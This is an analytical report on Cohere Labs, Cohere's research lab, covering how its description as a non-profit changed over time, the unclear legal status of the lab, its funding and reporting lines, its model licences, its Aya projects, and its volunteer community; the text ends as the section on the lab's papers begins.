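# Cohere Labs: structure, funding and relationship with the company Cohere

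## What Cohere Labs is, and what it was said to be

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sells them to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded the company in 2019, and by September 2025 it had raised about US$1.5 billion, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. A year later it signed an agreement to merge with the German firm Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Cohere (2026) describes both firms as providers of "secure, sovereign AI", which roughly means AI that a government or heavily regulated business can keep under its own control.

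Cohere Labs does research in machine learning, publishes papers and models, and runs programmes for people outside Cohere. It opened on 14 June 2022 as Cohere For AI, "a non-profit research lab and community", and took its present name in April 2025. Cohere pays for it. People have described the lab in terms that fit both a separate institution with one large donor and an ordinary department with an unusual mission.

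### From for.ai to Cohere Labs

Cohere Labs has its origins in for.ai, a volunteer research collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 so that people new to the field could work with experienced researchers. Gomez and Zhang were among the collaboration's founding members, two years before they co-founded Cohere. Cohere Labs gives this history in the Q&A on its website, and says that For AI "was brought back" in June 2022 as Cohere For AI. VentureBeat, reporting on the day of the launch, also called the lab an outgrowth of for.ai and said the original concept was returning with more resources from Cohere.

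The company's account is shorter. On Cohere's "About" page in August 2026, the entry for 2022 reads "we launched Cohere Labs, our open science initiative", with no mention of for.ai. The two accounts are compatible, but the company describes starting a programme, not adopting a community in which its founders had volunteered. The longer account makes the lab's independence seem to predate Cohere's involvement, but a loose group of volunteers has no payroll and little or no computing budget, and Cohere supplied both in 2022.

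Gomez and Frosst invited Sara Hooker to run the lab, according to Fortune (2025). Hooker was then a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and had helped to found Delta Analytics, a nonprofit whose volunteers do data work for other nonprofits. She wanted the lab to make machine learning cheaper and more efficient, and to open research to more people. She told VentureBeat that people usually enter the field through an undergraduate degree, a master's and a PhD, typically in the few parts of the world that offer them. She would consider the first year or two a success if a talented engineer from somewhere without that access joined one of the lab's educational programmes. This goal had no obvious connection to a product, which gives some support to the claim that the lab had aims other than revenue.

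### Two things "nonprofit" can mean

A nonprofit entity is a separate legal organisation with its own directors and accounts, and it may not distribute profits to owners. An internal division is part of a company and has no separate legal existence. People may still loosely call a division "non-profit" because nobody expects it to make money, but the word then describes the division's purpose and has no legal meaning.

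Whether a lab is a separate nonprofit or a division of the company affects who controls its budget. A company that funds a nonprofit can stop giving, and without other donors the nonprofit may well close. But money already given belongs to the nonprofit, and its directors decide how to spend it within the terms of the gift. A division has no money of its own. Its budget is part of the company's, and executives can cut it whenever they like.

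The directors of a nonprofit appoint and dismiss its head, so a company that wants a different head has to persuade the directors or have chosen them itself. The head of a division, by contrast, is an employee of the company and has a manager there.

The lab's legal structure also affects who decides whether to publish a paper that embarrasses the company or annoys a business partner. In a nonprofit, the decision belongs to people who have a duty to its stated purposes. In a division of a company, it belongs to the employer, which normally owns what its staff write and can delay a paper, ask for changes or stop it. Even if the company adopts a policy against interfering, it can later drop that policy.

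The lab's legal form determines who prevails when the lab and the company want different things, which may happen rarely but matters a good deal when it does. Legal separation does not guarantee independence, however. A separate entity whose only donor chooses its board could be as compliant as any department, and a division with tolerant managers might publish whatever it wants for years.

### The promise of June 2022

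VentureBeat's article contains the fullest account of what the lab was meant to be. The article describes Cohere For AI as "structured as a nonprofit" that would "rely on Cohere for resources and funding", with "a distinct separation" between the lab and the company to preserve the lab's independence. It also describes the lab as designed to work with many organisations and give the wider community open-source access.

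These are strong words, especially "structured as", which suggests a legal form and not just a charitable spirit. VentureBeat quotes Hooker at length on access and research plans, but the sentences about money, separation and structure are the reporter's own summary and aren't attributed to anyone. The claims probably came from the lab or the company, since a reporter is unlikely to have invented them, but nobody is on record as having made the promise in that form.

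The official announcement, Cohere For AI (2022), gives less detail. It uses the word "non-profit" in the headline, the first sentence and the closing description of the lab, but does not say who would pay or mention a separation. A "distinct separation" would have to consist of things like a board, a charter, a period for which Cohere had committed money, and a rule about who approves papers, but neither the announcement nor VentureBeat's article names any of these.

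Some small details of the announcement suggest that the lab was part of the company. It directed job applicants to Cohere's recruitment page and journalists to a Cohere press address, and Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, welcomed Hooker in it. These details are weak evidence, because new nonprofits often borrow an office and a personnel department from their sponsor, and a funder's chief executive will naturally appear in the press release. Still, on launch day there was little sign of separation from the company beyond the word "non-profit".

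The commitment to openness was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a lab publishes. The announcement dedicated the lab to "open source, fundamental machine learning research" and to open collaboration with other researchers. VentureBeat reported that the lab was already collaborating with Cambridge. But the announcement did not specify a licence, so it left undecided what outsiders could do with models the lab released, including whether they could use them commercially.

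TechCrunch raised doubts in its report on the launch, citing Cohere's investors, the company's ties to Google, and the precedent of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital. The first two concerns had an obvious basis. A month before the launch, *How Cohere, an AI startup co-founded by A&S alumni landed $170M* (Grady, 2022) reported that Cohere had raised US$170 million in two rounds within about a year, and people who invest that much expect a return. Gomez had worked at Google Brain, and Hooker was arriving from there. These connections show that the people involved came from a small circle, but not that Google had any say over the lab.

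The comparison with OpenAI fits less well, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under it, while Cohere was already a business when it set up a lab that it called a nonprofit. The more likely risk was therefore that Cohere would gradually come to treat the lab as another department, rather than that the lab would turn itself into a company. If the lab was a division all along, that change would require no restructuring or announcement.

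Hooker told TechCrunch that the lab would have to prove it would not turn commercial. Her reply was candid, and she was in effect asking people to wait and judge the lab by its conduct rather than its structure. A founder with a charter that protected the lab from turning commercial could have cited it.

### How the description changed

The lab continued to call itself a non-profit for about three years. In April 2024, the Cohere For AI profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, described it as "a non-profit research lab". By March 2025, Cohere For AI was calling itself "Cohere's non-profit research lab" on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Fortune used much the same phrase that month. The lab was therefore describing itself as Cohere's before it took the name Cohere Labs.

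Cohere Labs was still described as a non-profit after it was renamed in April 2025. Shortly afterwards, its description on Hugging Face was the same sentence with only the name changed, and in June 2025 Cohere's website still described it as "Cohere's non-profit research lab". Others accepted the description or went further. That same month, the Edinburgh Futures Institute, part of the University of Edinburgh, had a page describing the lab as a "registered non-profit", a claim that can be checked against public records.

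The June 2025 web page also called the lab a "hybrid lab", meaning that it has "both a dedicated research staff and support for open science initiatives". The staff are paid researchers, while the Open Science Community is made up of outside volunteers who collaborate with the lab without being employees. On Hugging Face, Cohere Labs Community hosts members' projects and directs readers elsewhere for projects led by staff. "Hybrid" does not refer here to a mixture of nonprofit and for-profit parts, as it often does in discussions of AI companies such as OpenAI. It did not replace "non-profit" either, since the page used both terms.

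Between June and December 2025, the word "non-profit" disappeared from the lab's page on the company website. A Cohere job advertisement circulating in August called the lab "the dedicated research arm of Cohere", while BetaKit still called it Cohere's "non-profit research division" in September. By December, Cohere Labs had a redesigned page about "shaping the frontier of ML research" (ML is machine learning), with no mention of nonprofit status. In January 2026, the Cohere Labs guide for members of its volunteer community introduced the lab as "Cohere's dedicated research lab".

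The removal of the word looks deliberate, because it was made in more than one place. On the lab's main page, the word could have been lost by accident when someone wrote new copy for a redesign. That is less likely on two other pages, which kept the April 2025 sentence except for that word. In June 2026, Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program*, a page about free access to Cohere's models for academic and civic projects, described the lab as "Cohere's research lab that seeks to solve complex machine learning problems". The Hugging Face profile of Cohere Labs had the same sentence in September 2026.

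The description on Hugging Face was edited at some point between April 2025 and September 2026, so the old and new versions may have been online together for a while on different sites. In late July 2026, Cohere still described the lab in its website menu as its "research lab that seeks to solve complex ML problems". By 13 August it had changed this to "Cohere's ML research lab", which it was still using in October. This later change shortened the label for a redesigned menu and probably has no further significance.

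The history on the lab's website records the renaming without explaining it and does not mention nonprofit status. In September 2025, Hooker was leaving, Marzieh Fadaee was taking over as head, and Cohere had just put the lab under its new chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau. BetaKit asked Cohere that month what its strategy for the lab would be, but had received no response by the time it published.

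The change in wording does not establish that the lab was a nonprofit until some time in 2025 and then stopped being one. If a separate nonprofit entity existed, the edit could reflect its closure or its absorption into the company, which would be a real loss of protection. If the lab was always an internal division, the edit changed nothing about who could cut its budget or stop its papers, and the newer description is simply more accurate. It is also possible that an entity still exists and the company has stopped advertising it, though it is hard to see why it would. Company and charity registers are better evidence than any web page, because they record whether an organisation was ever formed and whether it has been dissolved.

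## Legal status, money and reporting lines

If Cohere Labs is or ever was a separate nonprofit, it should appear in public filings that an internal division would not make. The founders of a federal nonprofit corporation in Canada file its articles with Corporations Canada, whose online register lists its directors and whether it is still active. A nonprofit that wants to give donors tax receipts must also register as a charity with the Canada Revenue Agency, which publishes charities' annual returns, including their income and spending. In the United States, most tax-exempt organisations file a version of Form 990 each year, and these filings are public.

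### The search for a registration

Web searches for the lab's former name, Cohere For AI, found neither a Corporations Canada entry nor a Form 990. This is only weak evidence that no separate entity exists. The searches did not query the registers directly or cover the list of charities, and search engines often miss register entries. An entity could also have a different legal name, or Cohere could have incorporated it in a province such as Ontario, which keeps its own register.

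The web pages that call the lab "registered" are weak evidence that it is. Cohere probably supplied the text of the Edinburgh Futures Institute page, which uses phrases like "our mission" and "we are committed to open sourcing code" and gives no registration number, date or jurisdiction. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Cohere*, applies the words "registered non-profit research lab" to Cohere itself, which is plainly wrong. Somebody seems to have mixed up descriptions of the lab and the company. Both organisations may have got the word "registered" from Cohere, so the pages do not confirm each other.

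"Registered non-profit" is also a loose phrase in Canada. Charities register with the tax agency, but other nonprofits have no equivalent registration and can simply claim their exemption. The writer may have meant that the lab was incorporated, that it was a charity, or nothing exact. Still, if the word "registered" came from Cohere, it is the best reason to think that an entity might exist, since it is an odd word to use for a department. Cohere For AI also has a profile on Idealist, a site for charity jobs and volunteering, which lists it as a "Nonprofit" in Toronto. The profile doesn't give a registration number either.

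No board, bylaws or accounts have been found for the lab. Its main web page, Cohere Labs' *Shaping the frontier of ML research*, covers papers, models, events and programmes, but not directors or finances. Small, obscure nonprofits often publish little about how they are run, but one that has been prominent for more than four years, as Cohere Labs has, usually has at least one publicly named director.

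Cohere writes about the lab's programmes as the company's own. In a blog post of 4 December 2026, it cited "its grants program" as an example of its commitment to open science, and contrasted itself with labs that "lock away their tech". A sponsor might write this way about a foundation it funds, but the wording is more natural if the programmes belong to the company. The available evidence fits an internal division better than a separate nonprofit, though a proper search of the registers could still show otherwise.

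### What the lab costs

The lab's budget and number of paid staff are not public. BetaKit put the whole company at 450 people in September 2025, without saying how many worked for the lab. According to the lab's own page, the Open Science Community has 4,500 members in 150 countries, but they are volunteers.

Cohere Labs charges nothing for its programmes and says that its support for educational outreach includes the computing that participants need, so the programmes add to the lab's costs. Salaries and computing are probably its largest expenses, as they are for most AI labs, but without accounts it is impossible to tell whether the lab costs Cohere a few million dollars a year or many times that.

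Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Cohere's support for the lab has grown or shrunk. A company can cut a lab's budget without announcing it, by leaving vacancies unfilled or giving the lab less time on the company's chips. Outsiders would notice only later, when the lab released fewer papers and models. A registered charity in Canada would have to report its total spending every year, so a large cut would show up in those reports.

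No donor other than Cohere is on record, which fits the plan reported in 2022 for the lab to rely on the company for funding. The lab's prospects therefore depend on how much money Cohere has and how it has promised to use that money.

### Where Cohere's money comes from

In August 2025, Cohere announced that it had raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, in a round led by Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital. The company said it would use the money to make businesses and governments more efficient through AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The announcement did not mention the lab. Cohere's annualised revenue had passed US$100 million in May, according to BetaKit, and the company expected more than US$200 million by the end of the year. This revenue is modest for a company that trains large models, so investors were probably paying for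 a good part of its research.

Cohere had far more to spend a year later. On 29 October 2026 it completed the first stage of a private round that it hoped would reach C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the companies of Schwarz Group, a large European retailer, led the round, and that Cohere's recurring revenue had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. Cohere would not say how much of the C$7 billion investors had committed, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first stage included "most of it".

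In March 2025, the Canadian government finalised a contribution of up to C$240 million to a C$725 million Cohere project to secure computing capacity in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). The federal record of the agreement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, lists the recipient as Cohere Inc., a "for-profit organization", and the purpose as helping Cohere to scale up and offer more AI products. Cohere may have to repay part of the money, and the agreement runs until April 2049.

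The grant record does not mention the lab. It lists collaboration between universities, nonprofits and businesses among the funding programme's aims, but that is standard programme text, not a condition specific to Cohere. The record also does not establish the lab's legal status, because a grant to Cohere Inc., a for-profit company, does not show whether a second organisation exists alongside it.

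The government later made a much larger commitment, announcing on the same day as Cohere's new round that it would buy shares worth up to C$1.6 billion as "a commercial investment". Under the terms that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) set out in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, the company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure there, and remain incorporated and headquartered in the country. It must also keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body. The government will pay in stages and expects regular reports on Cohere's progress.

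Another condition requires Cohere to invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates. Cohere Labs could help, since it already trains newcomers and works with outside researchers. But Cohere can meet the condition without the lab, and its first public plans suggest that it may. On 5 November 2026, Cohere promised more than 250 paid student roles by 2029 and a national network of research partnerships. It named the universities of Toronto and Waterloo and the AI institutes Amii, Vector and Mila as partners, but did not name Cohere Labs.

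In the same announcement, Cohere put its investment in Canada at more than C$4 billion from 2024 to 2031, including both research and development and AI infrastructure. Cohere had therefore already spent some of the money when it made the announcement. The total probably overlaps with the C$725 million computing project and with the infrastructure that Cohere promised the government. Cohere did not say how much would go to research, or to the kind of fundamental research the lab does.

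None of the commitments listed by Cohere or the government sets money aside for the lab, and Cohere could close it and still meet them all. The promise of Canadian jobs may slightly disadvantage a lab that recruits around the world, because a researcher hired in Amsterdam rather than Toronto would presumably not count towards the target. But a company with billions of dollars to spend is under less pressure to cut a small research group than one that is short of money. For now, the lab is probably at more risk from a change in Cohere's priorities than from a lack of cash.

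If Cohere listed on a stock market, it would have to publish a prospectus, which normally covers research spending and significant dealings with related organisations. Any significant funding of a separate nonprofit would probably appear there. Cohere was still raising money privately in late October 2026, and private rounds require no such document. It is not clear whether the company has started the listing process, which it could do confidentially at first.

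### Who the head of the lab answers to

Before the lab was renamed in 2025, Cohere's web page *We’re building the future of language AI* listed Sara Hooker among the company's leaders as "VP Cohere For AI", alongside the vice presidents for finance, marketing and legal affairs. The page also listed Martin Kon as president. BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team* reports that Kon joined in early 2023, so the list dates from a period when the lab was calling itself a non-profit.

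Hooker's title of vice president shows that she was part of the company's hierarchy. It does not rule out the lab being a separate entity, since an executive can run a foundation that her employer sponsors. But even if the lab had had a nonprofit board, the lab's head would have owed her vice presidency to the company whose influence the board was supposed to limit.

Hooker, who had led the lab since its launch, announced on 11 August 2025 that she would leave the following month. She stayed through September to oversee applications to the Scholars Program, the lab's mentored research placement. Neither BetaKit nor Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, reported a reason. Cohere was replacing much of its leadership at the time. Kon was stepping down as president, and Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist, was taking over from Saurabh Baji as chief technology officer.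 Hooker's departure is therefore poor evidence of a dispute over the lab.

Three days after Hooker's announcement, Cohere appointed Joelle Pineau as its first chief AI officer. Pineau had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) group. Hemmadi reported that she would lead the research behind Cohere's technology, advise on new products and oversee Cohere Labs. Cohere confirmed to BetaKit that the lab was part of her job.

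Pineau is thus responsible for both research meant to improve Cohere's products and a lab with broader aims. If the two groups want the same researcher or computing time, she can decide which gets it. It is unclear whom Hooker reported to, so this arrangement may have brought the lab closer to the product side of the company or changed very little. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with the "distinct separation" VentureBeat described in 2022.

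Pineau's plans were mostly about products. She told TechCrunch she was particularly interested in directing more of Cohere's research towards North, the company's platform for AI agents, which customers can run on their own infrastructure. She also wanted to find ways to develop agents in private and secure settings, and to create benchmarks for testing them. In *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau*, Zeff (2025) reported that projects at FAIR could take from 18 months to 10 years, and that Pineau would work to a much tighter timeline at Cohere.

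These remarks were about Cohere's research as a whole, and Zeff paraphrased them, so they are not evidence of a plan to put the lab to work on North. Most of Cohere's researchers are employed to improve its products, and the new chief AI officer would naturally want them to do so. Pineau could also protect the lab well, having spent years running long-term research inside a much larger company. The risk to the lab is more indirect. She could let it choose its own research questions and still give most of the new posts and chips to the teams working on North, because customers pay for those teams' results.

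In September 2025, Cohere promoted Marzieh Fadaee to head the lab. She had led language research at Zeta Alpha, a Dutch startup, before joining Cohere as a senior research scientist in early 2023, and had worked under Hooker at the lab. The choice of an internal successor suggests that Cohere wanted some continuity. Fadaee wrote that the lab was about "advancing open science, tackling fundamental research questions, and sharing knowledge broadly", and that she looked forward to working with Pineau. BetaKit described the appointment as a promotion by the company and did not mention a board.

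Fadaee is the most recent head on record, but that information is more than a year old and she may no longer have the job. Pineau's position could also change. Under the merger agreement that Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed in September 2026, Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of the German company, will become Cohere's chief research officer when the deal closes. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that closing was due later in the year. The roles of chief research officer and chief AI officer could easily overlap, and it is not clear which of the two would oversee Cohere Labs.

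After the merger, Cohere plans to keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre within a combined company of more than 1,000 people. The lab could collaborate with the researchers there or compete with them for the same budget.

### What Cohere promises the lab's researchers

A job advertisement from July 2026 gives the clearest picture of the lab's position inside the company. Cohere (2026) sought a senior research scientist to work for the lab remotely from Canada. The employer is Cohere, and the advertisement does not mention a separate organisation that would hold the contract. The post comes with the benefits Cohere gives its full-time employees, including health insurance, a pension scheme, six weeks of paid holiday and a trip to the annual company offsite.

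The advertised role also offers considerable freedom, as the researcher would "drive an independent, high-impact research agenda" and could "publish your findings openly". Cohere says it is particularly interested in work on machine learning's effects on society, and the duties include mentoring new researchers and collaborating around the world. None of this requires product work. The suggested areas of expertise include AI agents, which are central to North, but agents were a major research topic everywhere by 2026, and the list also covers efficiency, reasoning and several other fields.

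Earlier in the same advertisement, Cohere tells applicants that everyone at the company is responsible for making its models more capable and increasing "the value they drive for our customers". This is probably standard text in all Cohere's advertisements, and a manager at the lab might never refer to it. Read literally, though, it applies to the lab's staff too and conflicts with the promise of an independent agenda. The advertisement does not state which would take priority, who approves a paper before publication, or what a researcher could do if Cohere objected to one.

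A promise in a job advertisement still gives researchers some protection, because those who can choose between employers care about publishing, and a company that broke the promise would soon find it harder to hire them. Cohere therefore has a practical reason not to interfere with the lab's researchers most of the time. That reason is weakest when a paper threatens something the company values more than its reputation among researchers, such as a large customer or a government contract.

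## What the lab and the company share: models, computing power and people

Cohere pays the lab's researchers and supplies much of what they work with, including computing power and trained models. In return, it gets research methods, possible recruits and a better reputation among academics. The licences and credits of the models that carry the lab's name show some of these exchanges.

### Command R and the non-commercial licence

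In March 2024, Cohere released the weights of Command R, a language model with 35 billion parameters. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through the company. Command R was one of Cohere's commercial products, but its weights appeared on the lab's Hugging Face account.

Cohere For AI's *Model Card for C4AI Command-R* credited "Cohere and Cohere For AI" as the developers and listed the lab as the point of contact. After the lab was renamed Cohere Labs, it kept the joint credit under its new name without explaining what it had contributed. The model's default instructions describe it as "trained by Cohere", and businesses want its main features, such as citing documents and calling other software. The lab was probably more the publisher than the maker, though some of its researchers may well have helped make the model.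 The lab's head had a small part in publishing it, as Hooker's account approved a licence label for the model card on 13 March, the same day that prithivida proposed it in *Added license info to the yaml header*.

Cohere's *C4AI CC BY NC License* allows anyone to copy, modify and share the model for purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage". It is a standard Creative Commons licence with an added requirement that users follow the lab's acceptable use policy. The policy prohibits harassment, fraud and other harmful uses, but also "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes". AI companies often train new models on text from existing ones, so this rule bars a rival from using Command R to build a competing product. The rule protects Cohere's business more than it protects the public, although the policy opens with praise for "independent and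 open machine learning research".

A non-commercial licence is useful to a company that sells the same model. If Cohere had let businesses use the weights freely, customers could have run Command R without paying, and cloud providers could have sold access to it. Under the licence it chose, a university can use the model for free, but a bank needs an agreement with Cohere. The lab has also referred potential customers to the company. When mrfakename asked in *Question*, a Hugging Face discussion, whether businesses could use the output of one of the lab's models, a member of the lab's account replied that the restriction covered both hosting the model and using its output, and gave Cohere's sales address for anyone who wanted an exception.

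The free release also works as marketing. Researchers who test the model may find flaws that Cohere can fix, and students who learn to use it may later work for companies that buy AI. To download the weights, people must give Cohere Labs their contact details and agree to receive emails about both organisations' "research, events, products and services", though they can unsubscribe.

The model was valuable to researchers too, because few could have afforded to train one of that size. The licence is also irrevocable, so even if Cohere stops distributing Command R, people who already have it keep their rights as long as they follow the terms. Those terms include a use policy on Cohere's website, and the licence does not specify whether later edits to the policy bind earlier users.

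Command R has open weights but is not fully open. Cohere did not release the base model, the version that exists before training to follow instructions. OSAI Index's *Command-R*, an entry in a database on the openness of AI models, lists no documentation of the data used to train the base model. Researchers could therefore study Command R's behaviour but had little chance of tracing it to the training data.

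The licence does not name the organisation that grants it, so it does not show whether the lab was a separate legal entity. But the commercial rights almost certainly belonged to Cohere, because its sales team could offer exceptions only if the company controlled those rights.

Cohere Labs also has a page for Command A, the company's much larger model from March 2025. The page, *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*, gives the same joint credit and licence as Command R's. According to OSAI Index's *Command A*, a reasoning version followed on the lab's account that August, also for non-commercial use.

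### Aya

The lab started Aya, a project to build AI for languages that most companies had neglected. More than 3,000 researchers from 119 countries took part, according to Fortune. The lab released the first Aya model in February 2024. Willison (2024), in *Aya*, noted that the model covered 101 languages and that both it and its training data came under the Apache 2 licence. That licence allows commercial use, so any business, including Cohere's rivals, could use the volunteers' work on the same terms as Cohere.

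The training data contained 513 million examples in 114 languages. In its announcement, the lab attributed them to "templating and translating existing datasets", and Willison inferred from this that software had generated most of them. The number of examples is a poor measure of what the volunteers contributed, because people who speak a language can catch errors that automatic translation leaves in.

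It is not clear who paid to train the first Aya model. It was most likely Cohere, the lab's only known funder, but another company could have donated computing power. Anyscale, for example, has agreed to do this for a volunteer project on South Asian languages that Cohere Labs describes on its blog.

Cohere's contribution to the next models, Aya 23, is clearer. According to OSAI Index, the 35-billion-parameter version was built on Command R and tuned on the Aya data. Training a base model usually takes far more computing than any other step, so the company saved the lab a large amount of it by providing Command R. Gomez and Frosst also co-wrote the Aya 23 paper.

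The lab released this larger Aya 23 model, a modified Command R, under the non-commercial licence rather than Apache 2, probably to avoid giving businesses a free version of something Cohere sold. A volunteer who had worked on the Aya data could therefore use that data in a business, but not the new model the lab had built with it.

Aya was also good for Cohere's image. In March 2025, Hooker told Fortune that the lab had chosen a "critically underserved" problem and that "everyone else is scrambling to catch up". Hooker also described free access to Aya through WhatsApp, which the lab offered because so many people in Africa use the app. The free access had no obvious commercial purpose, but a record of work on neglected languages helps a company that wants to sell AI to governments around the world.

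### What the lab contributed to Command A

Cohere's technical report on its 2025 model, *Command A* (2025), is the best evidence of what the company gets back from the lab. Cohere built Command A for businesses. The report credits it to "Team Cohere", in a single alphabetical list that includes product staff as well as Hooker, who then led the lab; Fadaee, who later succeeded her; and Ahmet Üstün, the first author of the original Aya model paper. The list does not identify who worked in the lab or what each person did, so it cannot be used to measure the lab's share of the work.

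The report cites specific methods that Cohere took from the lab's papers, including multilingual data arbitrage. In this method, a developer draws on several models for training examples and trains on the most suitable answers, because even a strong model may be poor at a particular language, such as Turkish, or at certain kinds of question. Cohere used this to collect multilingual data for Command A. It also used a similar process in which its own specialised models all answered the same prompts and a scoring model picked the best response. Cohere found that the results could match or beat answers written by people, which matters in languages where good written examples are scarce and expensive.

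The lab has also studied reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good answers. A paper by Arash Ahmadian and colleagues, including Hooker, Fadaee and some of Cohere's technical staff, examined a simple method called RLOO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training favours each answer that scores above the average of the others. Cohere trained Command A with its own more general method, which is equivalent to RLOO in one of the two settings where the company mainly used it.

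Cohere also relied heavily on model merging. Separate teams trained six versions of Command A, each for a different area such as code, safety or languages, and Cohere then combined them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The report cites a paper by the lab on merging, but only as one of several sources for one step in training the coding version. The lab helped to develop the technique, but other researchers had been averaging models since at least 2018.

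The lab may also have tried out support for more languages before the company sold it. Cohere optimised Command R for ten languages but included 13 more in its training data. The lab then tuned Aya 23 for 23 languages, and Command A officially supports 23. The company was not simply following the lab, however, since it had already chosen to train Command R on the additional languages.

Cohere tested Command A with INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages that volunteers helped create. Its dozens of authors include Fadaee, Hooker and Jebish Purbey, a volunteer from Nepal. Command A averaged 74.3% on the languages Cohere reported, compared with 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic.

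There is less evidence that volunteers' data went into the model. *Command A* lists templated public datasets among its sources of multilingual training data but does not name them. That description would fit much of the Aya collection. Most of the lab's methods were also public, so other companies could have used them. Cohere's advantage was that it employed the people who had developed them and knew how to make them work.

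### Tiny Aya and Cohere's newer open models

Tiny Aya is a family of small models for more than 70 languages, with 3.35 billion parameters each. Gülen (2026), in *Cohere launches Tiny Aya multilingual AI models for 70+ languages*, reported that Cohere launched the models at an AI summit in India in February 2026. OODA Loop's *Cohere launches a family of open multilingual models* attributed the launch to the lab. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-global* again credits both the lab and the company.

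According to OODA Loop, the developers trained Tiny Aya on a single cluster of 64 H100s, Nvidia chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. This is small for commercial AI, but far more than a group of volunteers could normally afford. Cohere had trained Command A on its own H100s, so the lab probably used the company's hardware for Tiny Aya too.

The family includes a base model, which researchers can tune themselves. Cohere did not release the base model for Command R. The family also includes four versions that follow instructions, three of them for particular regions. According to *Tiny Aya*, a page in Cohere's developer documentation, the company offers these four through its API, the service customers use for its commercial models. The page does not list a price, so it is unclear whether Cohere earns anything from them. In June 2026, Cohere's website also listed Aya under "Products",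 next to Command, but called it a family of research models.

Anyone can download Tiny Aya and run it offline on a phone, but the licence is non-commercial, so a startup in Nairobi or Dhaka would need Cohere's permission to build a paid app on the downloaded model. Such companies are among the most obvious users of a small model for neglected languages. They are not Cohere's usual customers, so the company would probably lose little by letting them use it commercially, and the restriction is harder to justify than it is for Command R.

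More recently, Cohere has put its own name on open models. Cohere's *North Mini Code*, an announcement from June 2026, introduces a model for writing software as "Cohere's first open-source agentic coding model". "Open-source" normally means that commercial use is allowed, but it is unclear what licence the model has or whether its weights are on the lab's Hugging Face account. Cohere has since also promoted Transcribe 2, an open-weight speech recognition model, under the company's name. If this continues, the lab will matter less as an outlet for the company's models, and the lab's name will be a better guide to what its own researchers have made.

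### Grants, volunteers and recruits

The lab's Catalyst Grants provide free access to Cohere's models. One recipient is Lemy, a Toronto nonprofit tool that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services for people who need them. Cohere reports that Lemy uses Cohere's open models and two of its commercial search products, Embed and Rerank. The size and terms of the grant are not public. Free access probably costs Cohere much less than a cash grant of the same value, since the company only has to run models it already has. Cohere has featured Lemy in at least two blog posts.

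The Open Science Community involves far more people. Cohere Labs' *Open Science Initiative* lists collaboration with other researchers, exclusive events and the chance to contribute to open science as benefits of joining, but does not list pay. Cohere Labs' guide for members also offers advice on writing papers and finding jobs, along with more than 200 recorded talks.

Cohere Labs argues that volunteers gain a good deal from this, and gives Purbey and another volunteer, Ram Kadiyala, as examples. Purbey had few opportunities to do advanced research in Nepal. Through the community, he co-authored papers and met Kadiyala, and the two founded a research group that had several papers accepted by AACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The lab chose a success story, and most of the 4,500 members have probably done nothing comparable. But publications help people get jobs and PhD places,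 and these two might have published less without the lab.

Some of the volunteers' research also has little obvious value to Cohere. Abdelrahman Zayed, a member in Canada, wanted to know whether language models that give biased answers also show bias in the reasoning they write out beforehand. He found collaborators in the United States, India and Egypt through the community. They tested five models and found that the two kinds of bias were only weakly related.

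The case against the arrangement is that a company worth billions of dollars benefits from unpaid work. For example, volunteers helped write INCLUDE, a test that Cohere then used on a commercial product. The community also makes Cohere look generous and lets the company see how people work before deciding whether to hire them.

This objection seems too harsh as a general description of the community. Rivals can use INCLUDE as freely as Cohere can, members can work on their own questions, and Cohere used trained annotators and specialist suppliers for much of Command A's data. The objection is stronger for Aya 23. Volunteers had helped to create the data, but the licence required Cohere's permission for commercial use of the larger model. Under Apache 2, the volunteers could have used it commercially without asking, just as the company could.

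Some volunteers end up working for Cohere. In a blog post of 4 December 2026, Cohere describes Irem Ergun, who discovered the lab about four years earlier, joined the community immediately and now works on reinforcement learning at the company. She is also listed as a contributor to Command A, so she went from volunteering to working on a commercial model in under three years. This is a single case from a promotional post, and Cohere has not published figures on how many volunteers it has hired.

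The Scholars Program is a more formal way into research and may also be a source of recruits, though it is unclear whether scholars are Cohere employees during their placements. In November 2026, Cohere Labs' *Scholars Program* described applications as "currently closed" and suggested joining the Open Science Community instead. By 4 December, the website's research menu no longer linked to the programme, though it still linked to the community and the Catalyst Grants. It is not known whether the programme has ended. Placements like these often have a short application period each year, and Cohere has reorganised its menu several times, so neither change is good evidence that it has.

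## What the lab's papers show about its independence

A lab's published papers show what its managers allowed it to release, but not which questions its researchers avoided or which finished papers the company held back. A company could let its lab publish hundreds of candid papers and block the two that mattered most. The papers that could harm the company are therefore the most informative about the lab's independence, because a company able to block them had a reason to do so.

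### The paper list

Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* web page lists work by the "Cohere Labs team and Technical Staff at Cohere". It does not separate the two groups, so a paper being listed does not prove that anyone at the lab worked on it.
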